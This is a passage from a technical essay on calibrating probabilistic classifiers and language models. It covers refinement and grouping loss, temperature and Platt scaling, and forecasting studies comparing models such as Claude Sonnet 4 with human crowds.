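Refinement error depends on which cases share an output, not on the output's value. An invertible map gives different outputs for different inputs, so it keeps the same cases grouped together and leaves the refinement error unchanged. Temperature scaling is invertible, and so is Platt scaling unless its slope is zero. Even swapping A's outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 would leave the refinement error at 0.21, because a second map could undo the swap, although AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.30.

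A map that merges outputs can do lasting harm. If it changes both 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, A becomes B, and no later map can separate the two groups again. Under the Brier score, merging groups with shares w₁ and w₂ and frequencies f₁ and f₂ raises the refinement error by

w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × (f₁ − f₂)²

For A this is 0.25 × 0.4², or 0.04. The increase is never negative, and it is zero if the two frequencies are equal. Berta and colleagues prove that the same holds for every proper rule, because a single map applied to the original outputs can do anything a second map could do with the merged ones.

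The ties that isotonic regression creates are usually less harmful. Some arise by chance and discard real information, but usually only a little, because neighbouring scores tend to have similar true frequencies.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a more drastic example from medical diagnosis. If 70% of a classifier's "malignant" verdicts were right on held-out data, an engineer could assign a confidence of 0.7 to all of them. The diagnoses would stay the same and the confidences would be calibrated, but a doctor could no longer tell from the confidences which malignant verdicts were doubtful.

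They also claim that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, which they measure by how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers (AUROC). Their own results are mixed. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal numbers of images per label, only two of the seven calibration methods they tested had a lower AUROC than ordinary training. Most of the seven change how the network is trained, so the comparison provides little evidence about recalibration maps.

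With three or more labels, temperature scaling is still invertible as long as the user keeps the whole list of probabilities. If the user keeps only the top-label confidence, its refinement can change, because two different lists can have the same highest value. Suppose a network gives some images probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0, and an equal number of others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The network's top answer is right for 70% of the first kind and 50% of the second. At T = 1, all the images have a confidence of 0.6, and the Brier refinement error of that confidence is 0.24. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.55 and 0.46, which separates the two kinds of image and lowers the refinement error to 0.23.

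This information was already in the lower probabilities before the temperature changed, but a user who looked only at the top value had been ignoring it. Changing the temperature can also merge confidences that used to differ, so the top value can lose information as well as gain it. Berta and colleagues note that temperature scaling can alter AUROC on datasets with several labels, for a similar reason.

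### Refine, then calibrate

Engineers usually check the loss on held-out validation examples after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the network from the epoch with the lowest loss. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and Berta and colleagues found that the two reach their minima at different epochs. If a temperature can remove most of the calibration error after training, engineers might do better to choose the epoch by refinement error alone.

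Once a typical deep network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. This makes it overconfident on new images, so its calibration error rises, even though its refinement error may still be falling. The epoch with the lowest total loss on new images is a compromise between the two errors. Berta and colleagues illustrate this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, trained without the usual penalty on large weights to make the effect more visible.

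For the main experiments, they restored the penalty. They trained the 18-layer network and a wider one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs, holding out 10% of the training images for validation. In each run, they chose one epoch by validation log loss and another by validation log loss after temperature scaling, which estimates refinement error. They then applied temperature scaling to both networks, so any difference in test loss came from the choice of epoch. The average test log losses were:

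| Network and dataset | Epoch chosen by log loss | Epoch chosen by refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| 18-layer, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| 18-layer, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Wide, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| Wide, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

Choosing the epoch by refinement lowered the loss by 2 to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and made almost no difference on SVHN. The gains on CIFAR-100 are well outside the 95% intervals. Accuracy there barely changed (73.2% and 73.0% for the 18-layer network), so the improvement was in the probabilities, not the choice of labels. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy, a cruder measure of how well the network sorts images, worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, where the losses were 1.001 and 0.791.

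Berta and colleagues also tested boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. Selecting by refinement helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to show a clear benefit, partly because a small validation set makes the estimate of refinement error unreliable.

Refinement can also deteriorate before calibration. In a mathematical analysis of logistic regression with many features, Berta and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. Calibration error generally reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, while refinement error did when a few good features were mixed with many poor ones. Selecting by refinement error reduced the predicted loss by up to 25% in some of these settings, much more than in the image experiments.

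These results cast doubt on using raw loss to choose between networks. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, the network from the later epoch had a higher loss than the earlier one before recalibration, but a lower loss afterward. An engineer who chose by raw loss would have kept the earlier network, which was worse at distinguishing the images.

### Grouping loss

Even the best possible forecaster usually has some refinement error, because the available information doesn't determine every outcome. To separate this unavoidable part from the rest, let the true probability of a case be the frequency of true outcomes among all cases with the same inputs.

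Suppose that half of the statements C rates at 0.7 have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and that half of those it rates at 0.3 have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. C is calibrated, since the true probabilities in the two groups average 0.7 and 0.3, but its credence is off by 0.2 for every statement. Under the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among statements with the same credence, which here is 0.2², or 0.04. The remaining 0.17 of C's refinement error is irreducible, because a forecaster who knew every true probability would still have it.

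Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this three-part split for any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score in the example, it gives:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

But the true probabilities could also be exactly 0.7 and 0.3, in which case C has no grouping loss and an irreducible error of 0.21. The forecasts and frequencies are the same either way, so the reliability diagram is too. A recalibration map receives only the score, so it must give every statement rated 0.7 the same corrected probability. Separating the 0.9 statements from the 0.5 ones requires information beyond the score. The case-by-case temperatures of Joy and colleagues use the network's internal features,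 so they could in principle reduce grouping loss.

Irreducible error also depends on what the inputs contain. If a hospital adds a blood test to an X-ray, some outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted from the X-ray alone become predictable. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore treat irreducible error as relative to the available features, so only richer or better data can reduce it.

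The practical effect of grouping loss depends on the decision being made. Suppose the 200 statements each say that a particular patient has a disease. Treating a patient who has it gains 1 unit and treating one who doesn't loses 4, so treatment is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.8. A doctor who relies on A treats the 100 patients rated 0.9, of whom 70 are ill, for a net of 70 − 120 = −50. A doctor who relies on C treats nobody and gets 0. A doctor who knew the true probabilities would treat only the 50 patients whose true probability is 0.9, and would gain 45 − 20 = 25. Recalibration therefore prevents the loss of 50 but can't produce the gain of 25.

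*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that applying the threshold implied by the costs to recalibrated probabilities gives the best decisions available from the scores alone. Raising the threshold on A's original scores above 0.9 would work equally well here. The remaining shortfall is due to grouping loss, though grouping loss doesn't always cause a shortfall. For example, if a wrong treatment costs only 1 unit, the threshold is 0.5, and A, C and the true probabilities all lead to a gain of 40.

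Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound by using the inputs to split up cases with similar confidence. If half of the predictions at 0.7 come true 60% of the time and the other half 80%, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.1², or 0.01. It may be higher, since the true probabilities can also vary within each half. To find a useful split, they fit a decision tree to the network's internal features on one part of the data, then compare the frequencies on another part. They also correct for differences due to chance and for the small differences in confidence within each bin.

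They applied this method to 15 existing image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic regression didn't reduce it. After isotonic regression, the ConvNeXt network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

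A text classifier gave a similar result. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on five of the ten topics in a collection of questions from Yahoo Answers. They detected grouping loss on the five unseen topics, even after recalibration, but not on the five used for fine-tuning. Their estimate is only a lower bound, so failing to detect grouping loss on familiar data doesn't rule it out. Still, the contrast suggests that cases given equal credence are more likely to have unequal chances when they differ from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to language models that generate text and proposed a correction that accounts for grouping loss.

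## Recalibrating language models

An image classifier has one obvious set of outputs to correct, its label probabilities. But a language model can express a credence in the same answer in at least three ways, and each may need a different correction, so an engineer must first choose which one to recalibrate.

### Token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If a question has four options labelled A to D, an engineer can take the probabilities of those four letters and recalibrate them like the outputs of an image classifier. Many users know temperature as a setting that makes generated text more or less varied. Recalibrating with temperature uses the same arithmetic, but the engineer applies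 it only to the reported probabilities, so the text doesn't change.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. The probability of the words "George Washington" isn't the model's credence that Washington was the first president, because some of the probability goes to "Washington" and other phrasings of the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by having models judge proposed answers, including answers the models had written. The model sees a question, a proposed answer and the options "true" and "false". P(True) is the probability it gives to "true".

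The model can also write out its confidence, for example as "85%". Users who see only the model's text have no other option. A written confidence has no logit, so the engineer either calculates one from the number or fits the recalibration map directly to the number.

These credences can disagree within a single model. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked language models about future events and recorded both a stated probability and the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". For Qwen3-32B, the two credences were about equally good at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.664. But the stated probability was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.111 compared with 0.230 for the token probabilities. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern, with ECEs of 0.119 and 0.265. Dai and colleagues suggest that the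 reasoning generated before the "yes" or "no" makes one answer more likely and pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Calibration also depends on the wording of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", calibration got much worse, even for their largest model. A calibration result for a language model therefore applies only to the kind of credence and the question format tested.

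### One temperature after human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and many then tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their large language models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions before this tuning but looked badly miscalibrated after it. Dividing the tuned model's logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions.

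The overconfidence was expected, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earned the most reward. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and tuning multiplies all its logits by 2.5. The probabilities become 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.002. The order is the same, but the model is more confident in its first choice. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly.

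We'd expect a single temperature to succeed if RLHF had done something like this. Its success doesn't prove that RLHF did, because RLHF could have changed which answers the model preferred and also made it overconfident by about the same factor. Kadavath and colleagues call the test a quick experiment and warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't correct.

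They also improved calibration without fitting any parameters. P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model saw only the question and the proposed answer. It improved when the prompt also contained examples of other answers marked true or false, and additional examples mainly helped calibration rather than AUROC. The weights stay the same here as well, but the examples affect how the model processes the question. A temperature is applied only after that processing, so it illustrates the separability argument more cleanly.

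*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to conflict with the previous year's study on RLHF. It followed the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model through two stages of tuning. The first, instruction tuning, used examples of instructions and good responses. This generally harmed calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering exam questions. The study found no significant further harm from the second stage, RLHF, even after three passes through the data.

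Kadavath and colleagues compared RLHF models with purely pretrained ones, while Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model whose calibration had already worsened. Zhu and colleagues also ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration much less than ordinary tuning did. Their RLHF stage may have been harmless because LoRA made it mild, so the result doesn't show that RLHF in general preserves calibration.

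### Correcting Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts

Dai and colleagues ran a more recent and more detailed test, using yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted the recalibration maps on 1,917 questions settled between April and July 2025 and tested them on 1,614 settled between August 2025 and January 2026. The test events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes.

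One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and correcting them gave these results:

| Forecast | Brier score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, uncorrected | 0.146 | 79.9% | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 82.7% | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.129 | 83.2% | 0.724 | 0.038 |
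| Human crowd | 0.061 | 92.3% | 0.958 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling removed about two thirds of the ECE without changing the AUROC, and isotonic regression changed the AUROC by only 0.001. Both methods lowered the Brier score by 0.017, so if we ignore sampling error, calibration error made up at least 0.017 of the original score and refinement error at most 0.129.

Platt scaling kept the forecasts in the same order but moved some of them across the 0.5 threshold, which raised accuracy by almost three percentage points, or about 45 questions. Suppose Claude gives 100 events a probability of 0.6 and only 35 of them happen. Those forecasts count as "yes", so 35 are right. Lowering them to 0.35 makes them count as "no", which raises the number right to 65.

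In the test set, 83% of the questions resolved to "no", so moving doubtful cases from "yes" to "no" would usually help. Raising the threshold for answering "yes" could have produced the same gain without changing Claude's forecasts. An accuracy of 82.7% is also unimpressive on these questions, since answering "no" to all of them would have been right 83% of the time.

The Brier score better reflects how useful the forecasts were. Assigning every event a probability of 0.17, the overall frequency, would have scored 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. Claude's uncorrected forecasts scored worse than this, even though they contained information about which events were more likely. Recalibration made that information usable, but the corrected forecasts beat the constant forecast by only 0.012.

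The human crowd had a higher ECE than the corrected Claude but less than half its Brier score. Ranking the two mainly by calibration would therefore put the corrected Claude first. The comparison favours the crowd, because its Polymarket forecasts averaged prices up to the close of trading, when traders had later news. Still, the gap in AUROC, 0.958 for the crowd against 0.723 for Claude, is very large, and no recalibration map could have closed it.

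Dai and colleagues raised Claude's AUROC to 0.742 with a correction that used information Claude's forecasts didn't contain. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to produce a new forecast from the question and Claude's forecast. Its training data included both the outcomes and the human crowd's forecasts. A correction that uses the question can reduce grouping loss, but this model can also forecast on its own. Without seeing any initial forecast, it reached an AUROC of 0.650, close to the 0.655 of Llama-3.3-70B's stated probabilities.

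### Retraining compared with recalibration

A developer can also try to improve a model's forecasts by retraining it. Dai and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had retrained for forecasting with reinforcement learning. OpenForecaster-8B started as Qwen3-8B. Its training rewarded accuracy and a good Brier score, and the training data included 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Future-as-a-label-32B started as Qwen3-32B, and its training rewarded low log loss on 5,120 questions.

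The table shows the original and retrained models with and without isotonic regression:

| Model | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, corrected | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, corrected | AUROC, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.633 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.661 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.677 |

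Before any correction, the retrained models had lower Brier scores than the originals, by 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.021 for the larger one. After isotonic regression, the differences were only 0.002 and 0.003. Most of the retrained models' advantage was better calibration, which isotonic regression fitted on fewer than 2,000 questions could also provide. The original Qwen3-8B with isotonic regression had a lower Brier score than the uncorrected OpenForecaster-8B.

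Retraining raised the AUROC by 0.030 and 0.016, which the maps couldn't do. These gains are modest, and their exact size is uncertain because they come from one test set without reported margins of error. They are still better evidence than the lower ECE that retraining changed how the models tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Platt scaling made Future-as-a-label-32B slightly worse, raising its ECE from 0.046 to 0.061. A likely reason is that Dai and colleagues computed the corrected value as σ(ap + b), where p is the stated probability, instead of first converting p to a logit. The usual version leaves forecasts unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0, but no choice of a and b makes σ(ap + b) equal to p throughout, so a model that is already well calibrated can lose calibration. This may also be why isotonic regression left a lower ECE than Platt scaling for most models in the study, including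 Qwen3-8B (0.054 with isotonic regression and 0.094 with Platt scaling).

### Small models and the limits of a temperature

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions), and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen fitted a Platt map to the logit of the stated confidence on 200 questions and tested it on the rest.

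All 22 fitted slopes were positive, so the corrections never changed how a model's answers ranked by confidence. Shen proves that any group of answers selected by a threshold on the corrected confidence could also be selected by a threshold on the original confidence. If a model answers only when it is confident and a person handles the other questions, recalibration therefore can't reduce the model's error rate for a given share of questions answered.

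The smallest models' confidence scores had hardly any useful order to preserve. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, and Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, barely better than chance. When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones this poorly, the model can be calibrated only if its corrected confidence is near 25% on almost every question. Qwen2.5-0.5B was similar, with an ECE of 0.022 after correction and an AUROC of 0.522. In five of the 22 combinations, the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, so the more confident answers were, if anything, more often wrong.

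Temperature scaling failed on many of these models, because no temperature can move a stated confidence from above 50% to below it. If all of a model's confidences are above 50% and its accuracy is lower than that, then

ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

for every temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling, with its intercept, reduced it to 0.060.

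In eight of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100. Shen writes that all eight ended within one percentage point of the predicted minimum. But the published accuracies and ECEs show that only five came that close. The other three were within about three points, which still fits the theory well.

This limit applies to stated confidence, not to the token probabilities of four lettered options. A high temperature moves those probabilities towards 25% each, so the top one can fall well below 50%. An engineer might be able to recalibrate a model with one parameter using its token probabilities, but need two for the same model if only its text is available.

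Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead distinguish models that can be calibrated without losing accuracy from models that can't. They calibrate by further fine-tuning, which changes the weights. With a Platt map, the model's answers stay the same, so its accuracy does too, but the calibrated confidences can be almost useless for choosing which answers to trust, as with Gemma3-1B.

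Shen measured this practical effect. For each of the 22 combinations, Shen used a statistical test on the 200 calibration questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was below 20%, with 95% certainty. Only three combinations yielded one, and none did when the permitted error rate was 10%. The small calibration set is part of the reason, but low AUROCs also make it hard to find a group of answers with a much lower error rate than the rest.

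Before correction, calibration improved with model size, but not because larger models were more cautious. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every combination. On ARC, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 33.7% with 0.5 billion parameters to 91.8% with 14 billion, and its ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. The largest model was almost perfectly calibrated mainly because its accuracy had risen to match a level of confidence that small models also expressed. On the harder TruthfulQA questions, it was right 78.5% of the time and its ECE was 0.129. Even good raw calibration can therefore come from a match between a model's usual confidence and the difficulty of the test.

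### The same multiplier for people and a language model

In all these examples, the uncorrected model was overconfident. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had the opposite problem. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs a language model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news and produces a forecast, and a supervising model looks for disagreements and searches again to settle them. The combined forecasts were too close to 0.5, so the final step makes them more extreme:

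log(q / (1 − q)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the combined forecast and q is the corrected one. A forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.67, 0.85 becomes 0.95, and 0.5 stays the same. Alur and colleagues call this Platt scaling, but with a fixed slope and no intercept it is temperature scaling with T = 1/√3, or about 0.58. They took the slope, √3, from work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, so this correction didn't need a calibration set.

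They compared it with several alternatives on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Without correction, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. The corrected scores were:

| Method | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
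| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For each question, the middle column uses parameters fitted on all the other questions. Fitting improved on the fixed multiplier by only 0.0005. Parameters fitted on another benchmark gave a little over half of the improvement, an early sign that a fitted correction may not transfer well to new questions.

The correction may not account for all of the fall from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor, and in a separate comparison the supervisor alone reached 0.1125. If the corrected score includes the supervisor's effect and the uncorrected one doesn't, the correction accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.

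The multiplier improves the expected score only if the original forecasts are too cautious. Changing 0.60 to 0.67 lowers the expected Brier score if more than about 63% of such events happen, and raises it otherwise. Alur and colleagues attribute the caution to RLHF, which they think teaches models to hedge. In one of their examples, the model estimated the chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month. It calculated a chance of about 0.13% that the record would fall in any given week, but lowered its forecast of survival to 97% to allow for unlikely events. In a less convincing example, the model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and the index rose. Such rises had happened in about 61% of past months, so 60% may have been a reasonable forecast.

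Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median forecasts had their best Brier score with a multiplier of 1.72, almost exactly the √3 that Alur and colleagues had chosen for the AIA Forecaster, although that system's own best multiplier was 2.27. Both sets of forecasts were too cautious, and a multiplier of about 1.7 improved both.

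The correction also changes which forecaster appears better. The superforecasters' uncorrected score was 0.1110, better than the AIA Forecaster's average before correction but worse than its final score. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to correct both sets of forecasts. Their system still scored better when the superforecasters' forecasts were corrected with the best multiplier for them. However, even its lead over the uncorrected superforecasters could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

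The same correction helps both people and a language model, even though they arrive at their forecasts in very different ways. This may be because both sets of forecasts combine several opinions. Suppose an event has a 50% chance beforehand, and two forecasters each have separate evidence that makes it three times as likely to happen as not. Each correctly says 0.75. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at nine to one, or 0.90, but the average of the two forecasts is 0.75. Doubling the log odds of that average gives 0.90. If both forecasters had the same evidence, 0.75 would already be right, and the multiplier should be 1.

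If two such forecasters share some of their evidence, the best multiplier is between 1 and 2. The superforecasters' median combined about eight people's forecasts per question, and the AIA Forecaster combined ten runs that could each find different news. Both combined forecasts could therefore need a similar correction even if no individual forecast was too cautious. This could also help explain why Dai and colleagues found overconfidence in single forecasts, although they used different models and questions, and the models didn't search the news.

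The superforecaster result supports the separability argument, because someone who knew only that a set of forecasts needed a multiplier of about 1.7 couldn't tell whether people or a language model had produced them. But if averaging caused the excess caution, the multiplier carries some information about the forecasts' origin, namely how much evidence the combined forecasts shared. Fitting multipliers to the individual forecasts would help to test this. Multipliers near 1 would mean that the excess caution came from averaging, while multipliers well above 1 would make hedging by the individual forecasters the better explanation.

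## Where a fitted correction stops working

A recalibration map replaces each score with roughly the share of calibration cases at that score that turned out true, so it depends on the mix of those cases. If it changes 0.98 to 0.88, the correction suits new cases only if about 88% of those scored 0.98 are also true. The map can also fail on groups within the original data, because the average across all groups may not be right for any of them. Because it corrects each answer separately, it can also leave related forecasts inconsistent with each other.

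### Harder and easier questions

In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 corrected a network that produced a logit of 4 for every answer and was right 88% of the time. Suppose the network is then given harder questions, and it still produces a logit of 4 but is right 70% of the time. The corrected confidence stays at 0.88, which is 18 points too high, and the right temperature would now be 4.7. On easier questions, where the network is right 97% of the time, the correction increases the error from one point to nine, because it lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88.

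A change in the difficulty of the questions does no harm if the network's logits track difficulty correctly. Suppose the network produces a logit of 4 on easy questions, where it is right 88% of the time, and a logit of 1 on hard ones, where it is right 62% of the time. A temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence for both kinds, whatever their proportions. A correct recalibration map stays correct as long as P(correct | score) stays the same. If the map fails on new data, the network must be giving the same score to cases it has different chances of getting right.

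One kind of change has an exact remedy. If the share of true cases moves from r to r′, while the scores of true cases and of false cases keep their separate distributions, Bayes' rule says to add

log(r′ / (1 − r′)) − log(r / (1 − r))

to every corrected logit. If an engineer fits a map where 17% of events happen and uses it where half do, a corrected forecast of 0.35 should become 0.72. This requires the new rate but no new labelled examples. A change in difficulty has no such formula, because nobody knows in advance how far accuracy will fall at each score.

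Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They fitted temperatures on ordinary images and tested them on images with added noise, blur and other distortions. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but calibration worsened as the distortions became more severe. It worsened less for ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks.

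Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found the same weakness in language models answering maths problems. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the GSM8K test problems correctly but only 35% of the GSMHard ones. Qwen3-4B fell from 94% to 70%. For each model, the confidence was the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. Ma and colleagues fitted maps on each dataset and tested them on both, with these ECEs:

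| Model and test set | Uncorrected | Isotonic, same dataset | Isotonic, other dataset | Temperature, same dataset | Temperature, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.379 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 | 0.091 | 0.539 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 | 0.131 | 0.244 |

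Maps fitted on the easier problems always reduced calibration error on the harder ones, though most of the error remained. When fitted on the harder problems and applied to the easier ones, both of Llama's maps more than doubled its ECE, and Qwen's isotonic map multiplied Qwen's ECE by five. Overconfidence explains the asymmetry, because a correction that is too weak still moves confidence in the right direction, while one that is too strong makes the model underconfident.

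Llama's fitted temperature is 1.82 on GSM8K and 2.37 on GSMHard. The temperature probably acts on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so even a modest increase can move a lot of probability to thousands of unlikely tokens.

Maps also transferred badly between models, even in one case where the ECE fell. On GSMHard, a temperature fitted for Qwen reduced Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, which Ma and colleagues count as an improvement. However, the gap in the worst bin was also 0.304, so nearly all the answers must have fallen into that bin. Since Llama's accuracy was 35%, its confidence was about 0.05 on almost every question. This is closer to 35% than the original confidence was, but it's useless for picking out the right answers. On GSM8K, where Llama is usually right, a temperature fitted for Qwen raised the ECE to 0.824.

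When isotonic correction is fitted separately on each dataset, Llama appears about equally well calibrated on easy and hard problems, with ECEs of 0.056 on GSM8K and 0.064 on GSMHard. But its uncorrected confidence barely changed with difficulty. The uncorrected ECEs and accuracies imply an average confidence of about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard, a drop of 2 points, while accuracy dropped by 47 points. The calibration labels, not Llama, supplied the correct overall level of confidence on each dataset.

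Llama may still have had information about difficulty. By the time a model writes its final answer, its working has usually determined that answer, so the model can assign the answer's tokens a probability near 1 even if the working contains a mistake. When Llama judged its finished answers with P(True), its uncorrected ECE on GSMHard was 0.333 instead of 0.622. The failure was therefore partly due to the kind of credence that Ma and colleagues chose to correct.

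An engineer who can label some of the new cases can refit the map. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement, and that GSMHard needed fewer than GSM8K. GSM8K's problems are easier, so a random sample of them contains few confident mistakes, which refitting requires to estimate how overconfident the model is. Without new labels, the engineer has to guess how much of the correction will carry over. The AIA Forecaster kept a little over half of the gain when it used borrowed parameters.

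### Groups with different frequencies

Suppose a diagnostic network gives a probability of 0.7 to 100 older patients and 100 younger ones. Of these, 90 older patients and 50 younger ones have the disease, or 70% overall. The forecasts are calibrated and the ECE is zero, but the network is underconfident by 0.2 for older patients and overconfident by 0.2 for younger ones. This is grouping loss caused by age. It can also lead to miscalibration on new data. At a clinic where 80% of the patients rated 0.7 are young, only 58% of all patients with that rating will have the disease.

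A map that receives only the score can't separate older patients from younger ones, but one that also receives age can change 0.7 to 0.9 for the older group and to 0.5 for the younger group.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a general standard in *Multicalibration* (2018). Leaving aside an allowance for small subsets, a forecaster is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, to within an error α, if

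|P(true | forecast = v, case in G) − v| ≤ α

for every group G in the collection and every forecast value v. The groups can overlap, so the same patient may count among women, people over 60 and smokers. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is everyone.

An engineer can achieve multicalibration after training by repeatedly finding a group and a forecast value where the forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than α, then changing those forecasts to that frequency. Because the groups overlap, a repair for smokers may worsen calibration for women, but the process must end because each repair lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. The reduction equals the share of cases affected times the squared gap. If every repair affects at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.1, it lowers the score by at least 0.0001, so a forecaster starting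 with a Brier score of 0.21 would need at most 2,100 repairs.

The separability argument therefore covers multicalibration too. Unlike temperature scaling, multicalibration can also improve how well the forecasts sort cases. In the example of the 200 patients, using age lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, and the whole gain is in refinement, but the network may not have used age at all. Good refinement in the corrected forecasts is evidence about the network only if the map used only the network's outputs.

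Estimating a frequency near 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 labeled examples. With ten bins and one group, an engineer needs about 840, if the examples spread evenly over the bins. With 20 separate groups of equal size, the engineer needs about 16,800. If the groups are all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no characteristics, the total is about 860,000.

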